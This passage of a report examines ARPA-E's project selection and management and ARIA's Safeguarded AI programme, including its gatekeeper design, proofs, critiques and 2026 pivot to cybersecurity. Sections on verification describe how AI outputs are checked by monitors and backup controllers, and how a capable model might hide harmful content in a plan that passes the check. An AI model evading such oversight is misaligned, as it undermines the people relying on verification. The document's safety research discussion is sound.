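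The program's $35 million went to new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that did not use lithium. Funding a variety of approaches is one reason to depart from a ranking by review score. If the nine best-scoring proposals had all been for anodes, following the ranking strictly would have put all the money into one component. Reviewers could not easily have prevented this, since half of them reviewed six proposals or fewer. ARPA-E staff told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted a range of approaches, but the researchers could not tell from the data how many decisions this preference explained.

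BEEST later did well by the usual early measures. By the 2017 assessment, 60% of its projects had produced a patent, while most ARPA-E programs had produced none. This may be due as much to the choice of problem as to the choice of projects.

### A preference for champions

When Goldstein and Kearney put each proposal's highest and lowest reviewer scores into the same analysis, only the highest score had a detectable association with selection. One more point in that score was associated with an increase of 16 percentage points in the proposal's chance of selection. Directors thus tended to fund proposals that at least one expert strongly supported, even if another expert disliked them.

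Among proposals with the same mean score, directors also preferred those that divided reviewers. This finding is less secure because it loses statistical significance when the analysis excludes proposals with fewer than three reviews, whereas the preference for a champion becomes stronger.

Directors seem to have cared more about the idea than about the team. Scores for technical merit and impact predicted selection, while scores for qualifications and management had little or no relationship with it. Several directors said they ignored the scores and read the written comments, so Goldstein and Kearney counted how often reviewers used each of 15 words, including "novel", "risky" and "unrealistic". Only "creative" predicted selection after they accounted for the mean score. Reviewers used it in only 2% of reviews, and with 15 words tested, one could have predicted selection by chance.

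This pattern would probably help a proposal on AI specifications, which could easily divide its reviewers. However, Goldstein and Kearney did not record how many disciplines each proposal combined. Some program directors also discounted reviewers whose expertise was far from the proposal's topic. That is sensible for a battery proposal, but every reviewer of a cross-disciplinary proposal lacks expertise in some part of it. A program director would need to know each field well enough to tell a serious objection from a misunderstanding.

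### Did promoted projects do worse?

Of the 165 completed projects, 45% produced at least one paper and 42% at least one patent application. About 32% had some market or partnership success, such as private investment, a government partnership, a new company, a stock-market listing, an acquisition or a product. Only 8% achieved all three kinds of result.

Goldstein and Kearney then compared promoted projects with the others, adjusting for the program, the type of organization and the size of the initial award. The table gives the difference in percentage points. A negative number means that promoted projects were less likely to achieve the result.

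| Result | Promoted by mean score | Promoted by minimum score | Promoted by maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one paper | −5.5 | −2.3 | +7.4 |
| At least one patent application | +2.6 | −14.0 | −4.7 |
| Market or partnership success | +3.1 | +0.8 | +7.3 |

The only statistically significant difference here is the 14-point shortfall in patent applications among projects with a low minimum score. The harshest reviewers may have spotted real problems, but the result could also be due to chance, since Goldstein and Kearney made 15 such comparisons and would expect about one to pass the usual threshold even if there were no real differences.

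The study concludes that promoted projects performed as well on average as other projects. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because 165 projects are too few to give precise estimates. For patent applications, the data are compatible with promoted projects (defined by mean score) doing anywhere from 20 points worse to 25 points better. Discretion did not lead to obvious failure, but the study could easily have missed a moderate harm or benefit.

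A larger gap is that nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have done if funded. The study compares promoted projects only with high-scoring projects that the same directors also chose. It can therefore show that directors found low-scoring proposals that did about as well as their high-scoring ones, but not that they chose better than a panel would have. ARPA-E could learn more by funding a random sample of the high-scoring proposals its directors reject.

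The study grew out of consulting work for the National Academies' assessment, and Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. Neither fact undermines the figures, but both are reasons to want an independent replication.

### Changing and ending projects

ARPA-E's program directors still have discretion after projects are selected. By law, they must recommend ending projects that do not meet expectations, as the National Academies explain. Teams report every quarter, and the director rates each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed go/no-go milestones and may not recover. In the early years, 55% of the quarterly ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. A project rated red had a 66% chance of being rated red again the next quarter and a 5% chance of being rated green.

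Directors changed projects far more often than they ended them. They added or deleted a milestone in at least 45% of projects, and the share with any milestone change is probably higher because the agency's database missed changes to existing milestones. If a team failed to meet a target, the director tried to find out why and might lower the target, postpone it or remove it. If a team succeeded easily, the director might make later targets harder. On average, a project's schedule grew by half a year and its budget by $0.2 million.

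ARPA-E ended 25 projects early. The assessment gives the number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the termination rate was between 6% and 11%. All but three of the 25 finished with a red rating. Other projects recovered from several red quarters in a row and ran to full term.

Missing a go/no-go milestone at ARPA-E therefore did not automatically end a project. In the assessment's example, this flexibility protects a project whose lead scientist falls ill for a few months. It also lets directors avoid admitting that a project they chose has failed. A funder that relies on terminations to balance risky choices should check how often it ends projects early.

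Some evidence suggests that directors intervened in the right projects. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff often revised projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or budget staff had cut were less likely to produce early results than other projects that ended up a similar size. Size alone cannot explain that difference, so staff had probably identified weaker projects, though losing time or money midway may also have reduced early results.

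Goldstein and Kearney argue that active management makes a high tolerance for risk more productive. Their argument fits Azoulay and colleagues' idea that the elements of the ARPA model support one another, but it does not test that idea, because ARPA-E combined discretion and active management in all its projects.

Turnover among program directors seems to have caused less trouble than one might expect. About 70% of projects changed director at least once, because directors' short terms often ended before the projects did. These changes had no detectable relationship with early termination or final project ratings. Projects that changed director were more likely to file a patent application, probably because projects with extensions had more time both to change director and to file.

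### Comparisons with other energy funders

The National Academies compared ARPA-E with the Energy Department's Office of Science, which mainly funds basic research, and its Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds more applied work. About 13% of ARPA-E awards had led to a patent, compared with 5% at EERE and 2% at the Office of Science. ARPA-E spent $8.2 million per patent, the Office of Science $18.1 million and EERE $28.4 million. ARPA-E awards also produced papers more often than EERE awards. Their advantage over Office of Science awards in producing papers disappeared after adjustment for the size and length of awards.

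Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018), in *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, examined how often a single award produced both a paper and a patent, using nearly 4,000 awards that the department made to businesses, universities and others between 2010 and 2015. In the working-paper version, they put the odds of producing both at least five times higher for ARPA-E awards than for similar awards elsewhere in the department. ARPA-E's focus on technology did not appear to reduce its contribution to science. But the offices have different missions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of program directors.

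In the National Academies' analysis, ARPA-E projects that included partner organizations were more likely to publish, patent and attract further funding. Combining different strengths may have helped them, or stronger projects may have attracted partners more easily.

### Start-ups after the grant

A patent is useful to a company only if the company survives long enough to use the invention. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) tracks 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 and compares them with applicants that ARPA-E had rejected, start-ups that EERE had funded and other young clean-technology companies, for a total of 1,287 firms.

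After receiving their awards, the ARPA-E start-ups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, even after adjustment for age, type of technology, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. The rejected applicants and the EERE start-ups did not have the same advantage, so neither applying to ARPA-E nor receiving government money is enough to explain it. The directors may have helped their companies to invent more, or they may have been good at choosing inventive companies.

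Business results were less impressive. The ARPA-E start-ups were no more likely than similar companies to survive, be acquired or go public, and they had no clear advantage in raising venture capital. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that ARPA-E had not fully solved the "valley of death", the shortage of money between a promising prototype and a commercial product. But with only 25 companies in the sample, the true rate of venture funding could have been from 0.7 to 5.1 times that of similar firms.

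The ARPA-E start-ups did much better than rejected applicants, which raised venture capital at about a tenth of the rate of comparable firms. This is weaker evidence for ARPA-E than it looks, because 56% of the successful applicants had already raised venture capital before 2010, compared with 18% of the rejected ones. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for that difference, but not for qualities that only the program directors and investors could see. They also studied only a small group of rejected applicants, which had agreed to let ARPA-E publicize their ideas.

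An ARPA-E spokesperson told Physics Today that the study had ignored start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had funded. The objection has some merit. All 20 of the new companies that the National Academies traced to ARPA-E awards came from universities, and a study of companies that already existed when they applied would miss them.

ARPA-E has also struggled to find organizations to take over its results. The National Academies examined SWITCHES, a program to replace silicon in power electronics with materials that can handle higher voltages. They praised its choice of projects but noted that most big manufacturers were absent, so even a successful technology might have had no company ready to produce it. A program on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants had better results, and another Energy Department office went on to fund three of its 15 projects.

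### What short-term measures miss

Papers, patents and investment are early signs of progress towards ARPA-E's aim of transforming the energy system. The National Academies' data covered only the agency's first six years. Projects that led to patents took four years on average to do so, and many projects were not yet that old. Transformation takes much longer. Magnetic tape, for example, needed more than 40 years of development before it could store more information per dollar than printed paper, and in the mid-1980s its progress seemed to have stalled.

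Averages are also a poor guide when a few projects produce most of the value. Suppose discretion doubled the chance of a breakthrough, from 1% for other projects to 2% for promoted ones. About 91 of the 165 completed projects were promoted by mean score. They would produce 1.8 breakthroughs on average, and the other 74 would produce 0.7. More than a third of the time, the promoted group would by chance have no more breakthroughs than the other group. A sample of this size would therefore not settle whether discretion leads to more breakthroughs, even after decades.

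Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the National Academies' committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" in agencies like ARPA-E. The committee still used metrics, and reported no signs that ARPA-E was failing. This modest conclusion was about as much as six years of data could support.

The same measures would be even less informative for free AI specification tools. A program to build them would have to measure adoption directly and check whether the tools found errors developers would otherwise have missed.

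### ARPA-E in 2026

The National Academies published a second evaluation of ARPA-E in August 2026. According to the evaluation, as reported in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026), ARPA-E had given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects. Those projects led to at least 173 companies, which had raised a further $15.2 billion from private investors. These totals do not show how much the companies would have raised without ARPA-E.

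*ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), the National Academies' summary of the findings, reports that companies that won awards later gained more patents and follow-on funding than unsuccessful applicants. The business result is more favourable than in 2020, when winners were compared with similar companies. But the new comparison is with unsuccessful applicants, and the earlier start-ups also did well against that group. As before, the winners' better record may partly reflect the directors' skill at picking companies.

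The committee called for Congress to fund the agency reliably and to raise the budget of SCALEUP, which helps earlier award winners commercialize their technology, from about $40 million to $120 million. It also warned that more program directors now come from national laboratories or are late in their careers, fewer have worked only in industry, and a large majority have never worked at a start-up. The committee recommended recruiting a wider range of people, rewarding them for taking risks, and publishing lessons from projects that missed their milestones. If directors' judgment matters as much as ARPA-E's supporters believe, results from its first directors may not apply to the current ones.

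ARPA-E paid for the evaluation, as Congress had directed. The National Academies (2026) disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members. One advised a fund that invests in clean energy companies, including some funded by ARPA-E, and the other supervised researchers who had ARPA-E funding. The National Academies judged that they could not find equally qualified people without such ties.

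Politics now threatens ARPA-E more than its technical record does. The Trump administration has repeatedly tried to shrink or abolish the agency. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) requested $200 million for it, down from $460 million the year before. In April 2026, the department also listed ARPA-E awards among those to keep or modify, according to *Continued uncertainty* (2026), an analysis by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group.

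Because Congress could eliminate ARPA-E's budget in any year, the agency sets aside all the money for a project at the start, often three years' worth. This protects projects already under way but leaves program directors less money for new ones. DARPA can pay for its projects a year at a time and support a line of research for decades.

ARPA-E is still experimenting with how it chooses projects. In December 2026 it launched FASTER to speed up funding decisions for exploratory research outside its established programs (Patel, 2026, *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*). At the time of the 2017 assessment, researchers whose ideas fitted none of those programs could wait up to three years for the next open call.

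## Safeguarded AI: the original design

Britain adopted the ARPA model through the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which created ARIA. The Act lets the agency favour research that "carries a high risk of failure" if the benefits could be large, and it bars ministers from dissolving ARIA for ten years. ARIA can fund work through grants, loans, prizes or investments in companies. Its first Programme Directors each began by defining an "opportunity space", a research area that might lead to several programmes. ARIA (2023) required each space to be important if the director's ideas are right, under-explored for its potential, and ripe for new people or money to make a difference. By 2026 the directors had launched 15 programmes and funded more than 200 teams, according to ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*. The agency then began choosing the spaces itself so that new directors could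 start designing programmes at once. Its chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who designed HACMS at DARPA.

One of the first directors was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad" who had helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin. ARIA credits him with five years of earlier work on how mathematics could make AI reliable. In 2024 he designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on this idea.

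### Proof instead of testing

Developers usually test a language model by asking it many questions and counting the unsafe answers, or by having skilled users try to provoke them. In ARIA's 2024 programme thesis, Dalrymple objects that neither method covers questions nobody thought to ask. The same problem affects machines that act in the physical world. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars.

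The argument for Safeguarded AI includes a comparison of AI with early civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple wanted AI developers to offer similar evidence by setting an upper limit on the probability of harm and proving that it holds for every plausible starting condition.

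He planned to enforce this with a "gatekeeper", which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It lets an AI system act only if a valid proof certificate shows that the system meets the specification. Some AI models would help scientists write the world model, others would search for proofs, and a training process would produce the system that acts. People would review every change to the world model and the specification, much as programmers review each other's code.

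Nobody would have to trust the AI that finds the proofs. Even when a proof is extremely hard to find, a few hundred lines of code can check it, and experts can verify that code separately.

### A battery and a hospital

Suppose an AI controller manages a large battery in a small town. It earns money by selling stored electricity on winter evenings, when prices peak. The town's hospital gets power from the main line and has its own generator. If both failed, a charged battery could keep the hospital running.

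Engineers first write the world model, helped by AI assistants that extract data from equipment records and scientific papers. The model describes the battery's charge, the line, the generator and the effect of each action the controller can take. The line fails on at most 1 calm evening in 1,000 and at most 1 stormy evening in 100, and the generator fails to start at most 1 time in 50. Nobody trusts the long-range forecast enough to put a probability on storms, so the model allows both kinds of evening and the proof has to hold for either. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities "Knightian".

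The town then decides how much risk to accept. Dalrymple's thesis contains an example of such a limit, which in words is:

P(someone is harmed when the controller acts, but would not have been harmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The comparison with doing nothing excludes accidents that the controller did not cause. In this example, doing nothing means leaving the battery charged, the harm is a power cut at the hospital, and the limit applies to each evening.

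A controller that empties the battery every evening causes a power cut whenever the line and the generator both fail. If these failures are independent, the probability on a calm evening is at most 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 2 in 100,000, which is well within the limit. On a stormy evening it could be 1/100 × 1/50, or 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit. The proof fails, so the gatekeeper keeps the controller switched off, and the verifier returns the stormy evening as a counterexample. The training process adds this case to its data. The next version keeps enough charge for the hospital on stormy evenings, so it adds no risk then, and the proof succeeds.

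A real grid has far too many states for anyone to work out the risk by multiplying a few probabilities by hand. One certificate Dalrymple suggests for such systems is a supermartingale. The AI searching for a proof gives every state of the grid a danger score, which is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the hospital has lost power. It then shows that from any safe state, the expected score after the next step is no higher than the current score. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no greater than the starting score, so a starting score of 0.0001 proves a limit of 1 in 10,000. Finding suitable scores may take a great deal of computing, but the checker only has to confirm that they have these properties.

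The proof's guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, so the design also includes checks during operation. A monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions, and a simple backup controller takes over if they diverge. In one arrangement that Dalrymple cites, a verifier checks before every action whether the backup could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes control. The backup for the battery might just keep it full.

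Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for the risk that the model is wrong. If the probability of an error is at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof of safety for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the town's engineers think their model is wrong on at most 1 evening in 10,000. The probability that it is right every evening for a year is then at least 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 96.4%. The guarantee could fail in about one year out of 28, although a wrong model does not always lead to harm. On any evening, a modelling error could be as likely as the harm that the town agreed to tolerate, so a tighter proof would be of little use without a better model.

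### Dividing the work among disciplines

Dalrymple designed each of the three main technical areas to answer a different objection. TA1 addressed the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. TA2 addressed the objection that, even if this is possible, the resulting AI systems would be uncompetitive, and TA3 the objection that nobody would use them. ARIA then split TA1 into four parts.

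| Technical area | Main expertise | What it had to hand over | Teams and funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | Category theory, probability, logic | Definitions of the languages for models, specifications and proofs | 22 projects |
| TA1.2 Backend | Software engineering, applied mathematics | A working proof checker and a shared store of models | 3 to 6 teams planned with TA1.3, for £14.2 million |
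| TA1.3 Human-computer interaction | Interface design | Tools for writing and reviewing models and specifications | Included in TA1.2's figures |
| TA1.4 Sociotechnical integration | Social choice, law, governance | Procedures for agreeing on specifications and acceptable risks | 6 teams |
| TA2 Machine learning | AI research and engineering | AI for modelling, proof search and training controllers | £18 million planned for one non-profit |
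| TA3 Applications | Energy, health care, business processes | Requirements, test problems and, later, working products | 9 teams |

The theorists had to start first. Each existing modelling language suits a certain kind of problem, but Dalrymple wanted to connect them because, for example, a lockdown during an epidemic also changes electricity demand. Many of the projects drew on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Others worked on combining probabilities with Knightian uncertainty, or on the logic of specifications. ARIA wanted the theorists to produce together a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. In the thesis, ARIA proposed to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work, and expected some to change problems every few months.

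In TA1.2, professional programmers would turn these definitions into software. The software had to accept or reject each proof and, when one failed, give TA2's training process the reason, as the verifier did with the stormy evening. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), a notice of the funding call, gives TA1.2 projects 27 months and TA1.3 projects 30, with a go/no-go decision after the first 12. ARIA did not expect any single applicant to have all the necessary skills.

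The six TA1.4 teams worked on the questions that the town faced when it chose its limit. ARIA names Markus Brill at the University of Warwick as the leader of a project that used social choice theory to combine people's safety preferences. Cullen O'Keefe at the Institute for Law & AI led one on AI that follows the law, and Aviv Ovadya at the AI & Democracy Foundation led one on deliberation about specifications. A team at Birmingham and a German research centre studied how to verify an AI system's safety while preserving privacy. One of its members, Mirco Giacobbe, also had a TA1.1 project on supermartingale certificates.

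For TA2, Dalrymple wanted a single institution with strong security and a board whose only mission would be to ensure that the benefits of releasing anything outweighed the risks. ARIA offered up to five teams 3.5 months of funding to prepare full proposals, but later cancelled this technical area.

TA3 was originally last in the funding sequence. After experts told Dalrymple to learn early what users needed, he moved its first phase to second. The application teams would draft models and specifications by hand before the software was ready, and set the tests by which ARIA would judge TA2. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes one of these teams' projects, SAGEflex. The project aims to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid by training many AI agents to make local decisions together.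 Thomas Morstyn, a power systems researcher, leads it with Jakob Foerster, who works on multi-agent AI. Another Oxford team is working on guarantees for AI that automates business processes.

Ownership rules also differed by area. TA1's software had to be open source because Dalrymple hoped that rival companies and countries would one day use it to check each other's systems. TA2 had to keep most of its methods secret because they could also make AI more useful to people with harmful aims. Teams in TA3 could own their products in the ordinary way.

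The plan depended on a long series of handovers, so a delay in the theory could hold up the software, the training process and finally the applications. Dalrymple planned quarterly workshops at which neighbouring teams would agree on the format of what they handed over. He also asked in the thesis how each group could start early by using a rough version of what it would later need.

Some of these teams would probably have struggled to win ordinary grants. Two of the TA1.1 researchers, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, had no institutional backing, and another project went to a small company, Hashberg. TA1.2's programmers would have had few papers, and TA1.4's work on collective preferences had no obvious panel to review it. University groups in verification and probability had better prospects, because those fields have their own journals and reviewers. But separate grants would not have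 required 22 groups of theorists to agree on one set of languages, or paid engineers to build software from those languages.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safety mostly accept that AI could find and check the proofs, but they doubt that the proofs would be about the real world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers proved that bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. Software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions, according to an analysis he cites. He adds that self-driving cars have no formal guarantee against crashing, despite heavy investment and a strong commercial motive to produce one.

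The battery example has the same weakness. Its proof assumes that the line and the generator fail independently, but a flood could disable both in the same hour. The conclusion would then be false even though every step of the proof was correct.

Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple on the programme, answers Dickson and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a model can be vague without being wrong. For example, it may be impossible to predict a machine's exact temperature but possible to show that it will stay below 50 degrees. She calls such a model a "sound overapproximation" because it allows everything that could happen and some things that could not.

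The town's engineers could follow this advice by dropping the assumption of independence. They would then have to allow for the line and generator failing together on as many as 1 calm evening in 1,000, ten times the limit. The controller would have to keep a reserve for the hospital every evening and would earn less. That loss of income may be acceptable for a battery, but in a more complicated system, a model conservative enough to be sound might rule out every useful action.

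Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would usually happen. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and attended the workshop where Dalrymple and others drafted their 2024 paper. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls the claim that sound, useful models are feasible "risible". In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says of the gatekeeper design, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would prefer researchers to study the possible dangers directly.

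Dalrymple and colleagues have two general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is persuasive, because an inspector could find the independence assumption in the battery proof and object to it, but might never discover a similar assumption in a set of test results. The second is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because a system could predict the world well with a neural network that nobody can audit, and it could succeed at a dangerous plan without being able to prove any limit on the probability of failure.

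The dispute is partly about what proponents promise, which Dickson takes to be a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can allow a small probability of harm, as the limit in the battery example does. Dickson still has a point, because a probability from a poor model is only an estimate, however rigorous the calculation.

Proponents also disagree about how much a model has to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will not make dangerous sequences. Dickson thinks that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann would ask only whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and Dickson notes that a sequence can do harm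 in other ways, such as gene editing. Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's co-authors, would let the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. His version is the most practical, mainly because people do the difficult biology beforehand, when they write the list.

Ammann accepts that the approach suits only some problems. It works best where the science is well established and small differences do not have unpredictable effects, as in electricity grids and supply chains. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates argue the approach is feasible by pointing to narrow domains, but argue it is important by pointing to the dangers of general AI. Ammann replies that many narrow guarantees would still protect infrastructure that a hostile AI might attack. That is a benefit, but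 it would not make the general AI systems themselves safer.

The two sides also disagreed about how AI would help. Dickson predicted that it would help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications, where help would come too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up modelling as they had sped up programming, with experts checking the results. AI has since become far better at mathematics, and ARIA cites rapid AI progress as one reason the programme later changed direction. The progress in mathematics supports the optimists on proofs, but it does not settle whether people can check large AI-written models of the physical world.

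### Who writes the specification?

For the battery, a sentence is enough to specify the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0, where there is none, to 7, where the specification covers everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for a few well-defined properties are at level 3. A chatbot that must never misinform anyone would need a much higher level. Dickson observes that even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

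The proponents' best response is to specify less. Engineers can define safety for a whole car, such as never hitting a pedestrian, without defining what it means for the camera software to recognize one correctly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a specification only has to describe the states a system must avoid, not everything its users value. A backup controller makes the task easier still, because the verifier only has to show that the backup can recover from whatever the advanced system does. AI could also search for gaps in the specification by inventing situations that satisfy it but would alarm the people who wrote it.

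These methods reduce the technical difficulty, but a town would still have to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is an acceptable risk. Patients at the hospital might want a stricter limit than residents who would save money on their bills. Dalrymple recognized that his methods would work for any specification, including one written without regard for the people it affected. In his original plan, a "sociotechnical gate" within TA2 would have let groups of stakeholders debate the risks and decide whether to allow each deployment. ARIA instead gave this subject its own technical area, TA1.4, whose researchers could develop ways to make such decisions but had no authority over a company that used the software.

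### Would developers accept the constraint?

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified systems could compete. The neural networks in today's leading AI models are far too large for verification tools, and he does not expect conventional software to match them at the tasks they do best. Ammann agrees that the networks are too large but says nobody needs to verify them. The large model could propose a plan or train a smaller controller, and the gatekeeper would check only that plan or controller.

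A capable model might still hide something harmful in a plan that passes the check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only one that meets the specification. The model could then only give that plan or refuse, so it could communicate at most one bit of information. A grid operator usually has many acceptable plans, so this would work only if the specification also included a rule for choosing one. Where uniqueness is impractical, she suggests a looser limit on the model's freedom of choice.

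Cost is another obstacle, since companies have a reason to skip any safety measure that slows them down. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall over time. A company has to repeat its tests for every new AI model, but could reuse a world model and a specification. The saving would be greatest in fields that change slowly, but Britain's electricity grid, with millions of new devices, would need frequent updates to its world model.

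Some users would want Safeguarded AI mainly for its guarantees. Morstyn says that grid operators have not adopted the kind of AI he works on because it lacks safety guarantees. This is his own account, but it makes sense for an industry where one failure can cut power to a city. Companies that build general AI models are in a different position because their customers already use chatbots without guarantees. Even Ammann does not think the approach would work for chatbots.

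Dalrymple used a simplified game-theoretic model to work out when companies and governments would agree to use their most powerful AI only inside verified systems. He found that such an agreement could hold if the world needed the restriction for less than 15 years and verified systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Each participant would then do better by keeping to the agreement as long as the others did. Five per cent is a low threshold, but AI companies would have to receive enough of that value to accept giving up the rest. If most of it went to electricity networks and hospitals, they would have much less reason to cooperate.

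Max Tegmark, another co-author of the 2024 paper, would not leave the choice to them. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety limits, and compares this to the ban on selling medicines without such limits. A legal requirement would remove the advantage of ignoring safety, at least in countries that enforced it. But it would effectively ban chatbots with general intelligence if, as Ammann believes, nobody can formally specify what makes a chatbot safe.

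Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" but said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that could test it. Dalrymple had planned for such a test. By the end of the programme, he wanted an AI system to be more efficient and more robust than existing methods in at least one field, in a use worth billions of pounds at full scale. When ARIA cancelled TA2, the teams working towards that goal lost the machine-learning tools they had expected to use.

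## Safeguarded AI: the changes of 2025 and 2026

Between November 2025 and May 2026, ARIA cancelled two of Safeguarded AI's planned competitions, appointed a new director and changed the programme's goal. It explained each change publicly, though it presented them in a favourable light.

### Two cancelled competitions

In TA2, the machine-learning area, ARIA first offered teams money to prepare full proposals. DevelopmentAid's grants listing *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) shows that by late June 2025 ARIA was advertising the second phase, which offered £18 million to a single team. ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed.

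Dalrymple gave his reasons in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills TA2 was meant to develop, so a dedicated team looked much less valuable. He told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. One of them, the chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized this was possible. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

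Early in 2026, ARIA also dropped the second phase of TA3, the applications area. TA3 was supposed to show that companies could deploy powerful AI inside verified systems, which would be much less risky than offering it to everyone through a chat window. The plan assumed developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. ARIA concluded that this assumption was false because of rapid progress. The nine existing teams could finish their first-phase projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

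In April, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Nora Ammann took over as Programme Director. Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years, and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) gives three years as the usual term, with a possible two-year extension. ARIA still listed Ammann as director in autumn 2026, with Agustín Martínez Suñé as science and technology lead. Changes of director did little visible harm to projects at ARPA-E, and this one should have been easier than most because Ammann had helped run Safeguarded AI from the start and took part in the conversation that ended TA2.

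### A new goal

In the May 2026 programme thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved TA2's £18 million to the tools in TA1. An early international agreement to use powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper had also become less likely. ARIA therefore turned to "societal resilience", which in practice means making important systems harder to attack or break. It also renumbered the technical areas, so applications, formerly TA3, became TA2.

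| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show that powerful AI can work within proven limits, and build agreement to deploy it only that way | Make modelling and proof cheap enough to protect important systems |
| Machine learning | A new non-profit with £18 million | General AI models developed outside the programme |
| Tools | Mainly for controlling physical systems | Also for software, hardware and groups of AI agents |
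| Applications | Energy, health care and business processes | Cybersecurity first, with physical systems later |

The case for starting with cybersecurity is that AI has made attacks easier. According to ARIA's call for proposals, one of Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Developers can use the same models to find and fix bugs first, but Ammann doubts that this is enough. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to a technology society (SoTA Letters), she argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, and that defenders also need time to install each fix on old systems that cannot easily be switched off. A proof could rule out a whole class of bugs at once.

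ARIA restricts this argument to what it calls "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a machine. This excludes phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as measuring a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. That figure is better read as the size of the problem than as a forecast, because preventing losses on that scale would require proofs covering nearly all the world's vulnerable software.

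Cybersecurity is also a much easier subject for guaranteed safety than the physical world. Dickson's main objection to the original programme was that nobody could model the world well enough for the proofs to mean anything. Engineers design computers to follow exact rules, so a model of a computer can be far more complete than a model of a town or a human body. Some of those rules still need to be written down precisely, because manufacturers typically describe a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose that cont

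ains ambiguities. Engineers can do this given enough time, but Dickson doubted that anyone could do the equivalent for a new virus. The new direction therefore makes success more likely but leaves his objection largely untested.

### Tools for many AI agents

Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the operating-system kernel that HACMS relied on, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI agents could search for proofs much faster, but existing proof software is designed for a person editing text files. ARIA wants TA1.2 to build a shared database that large numbers of agents can use at the same time.

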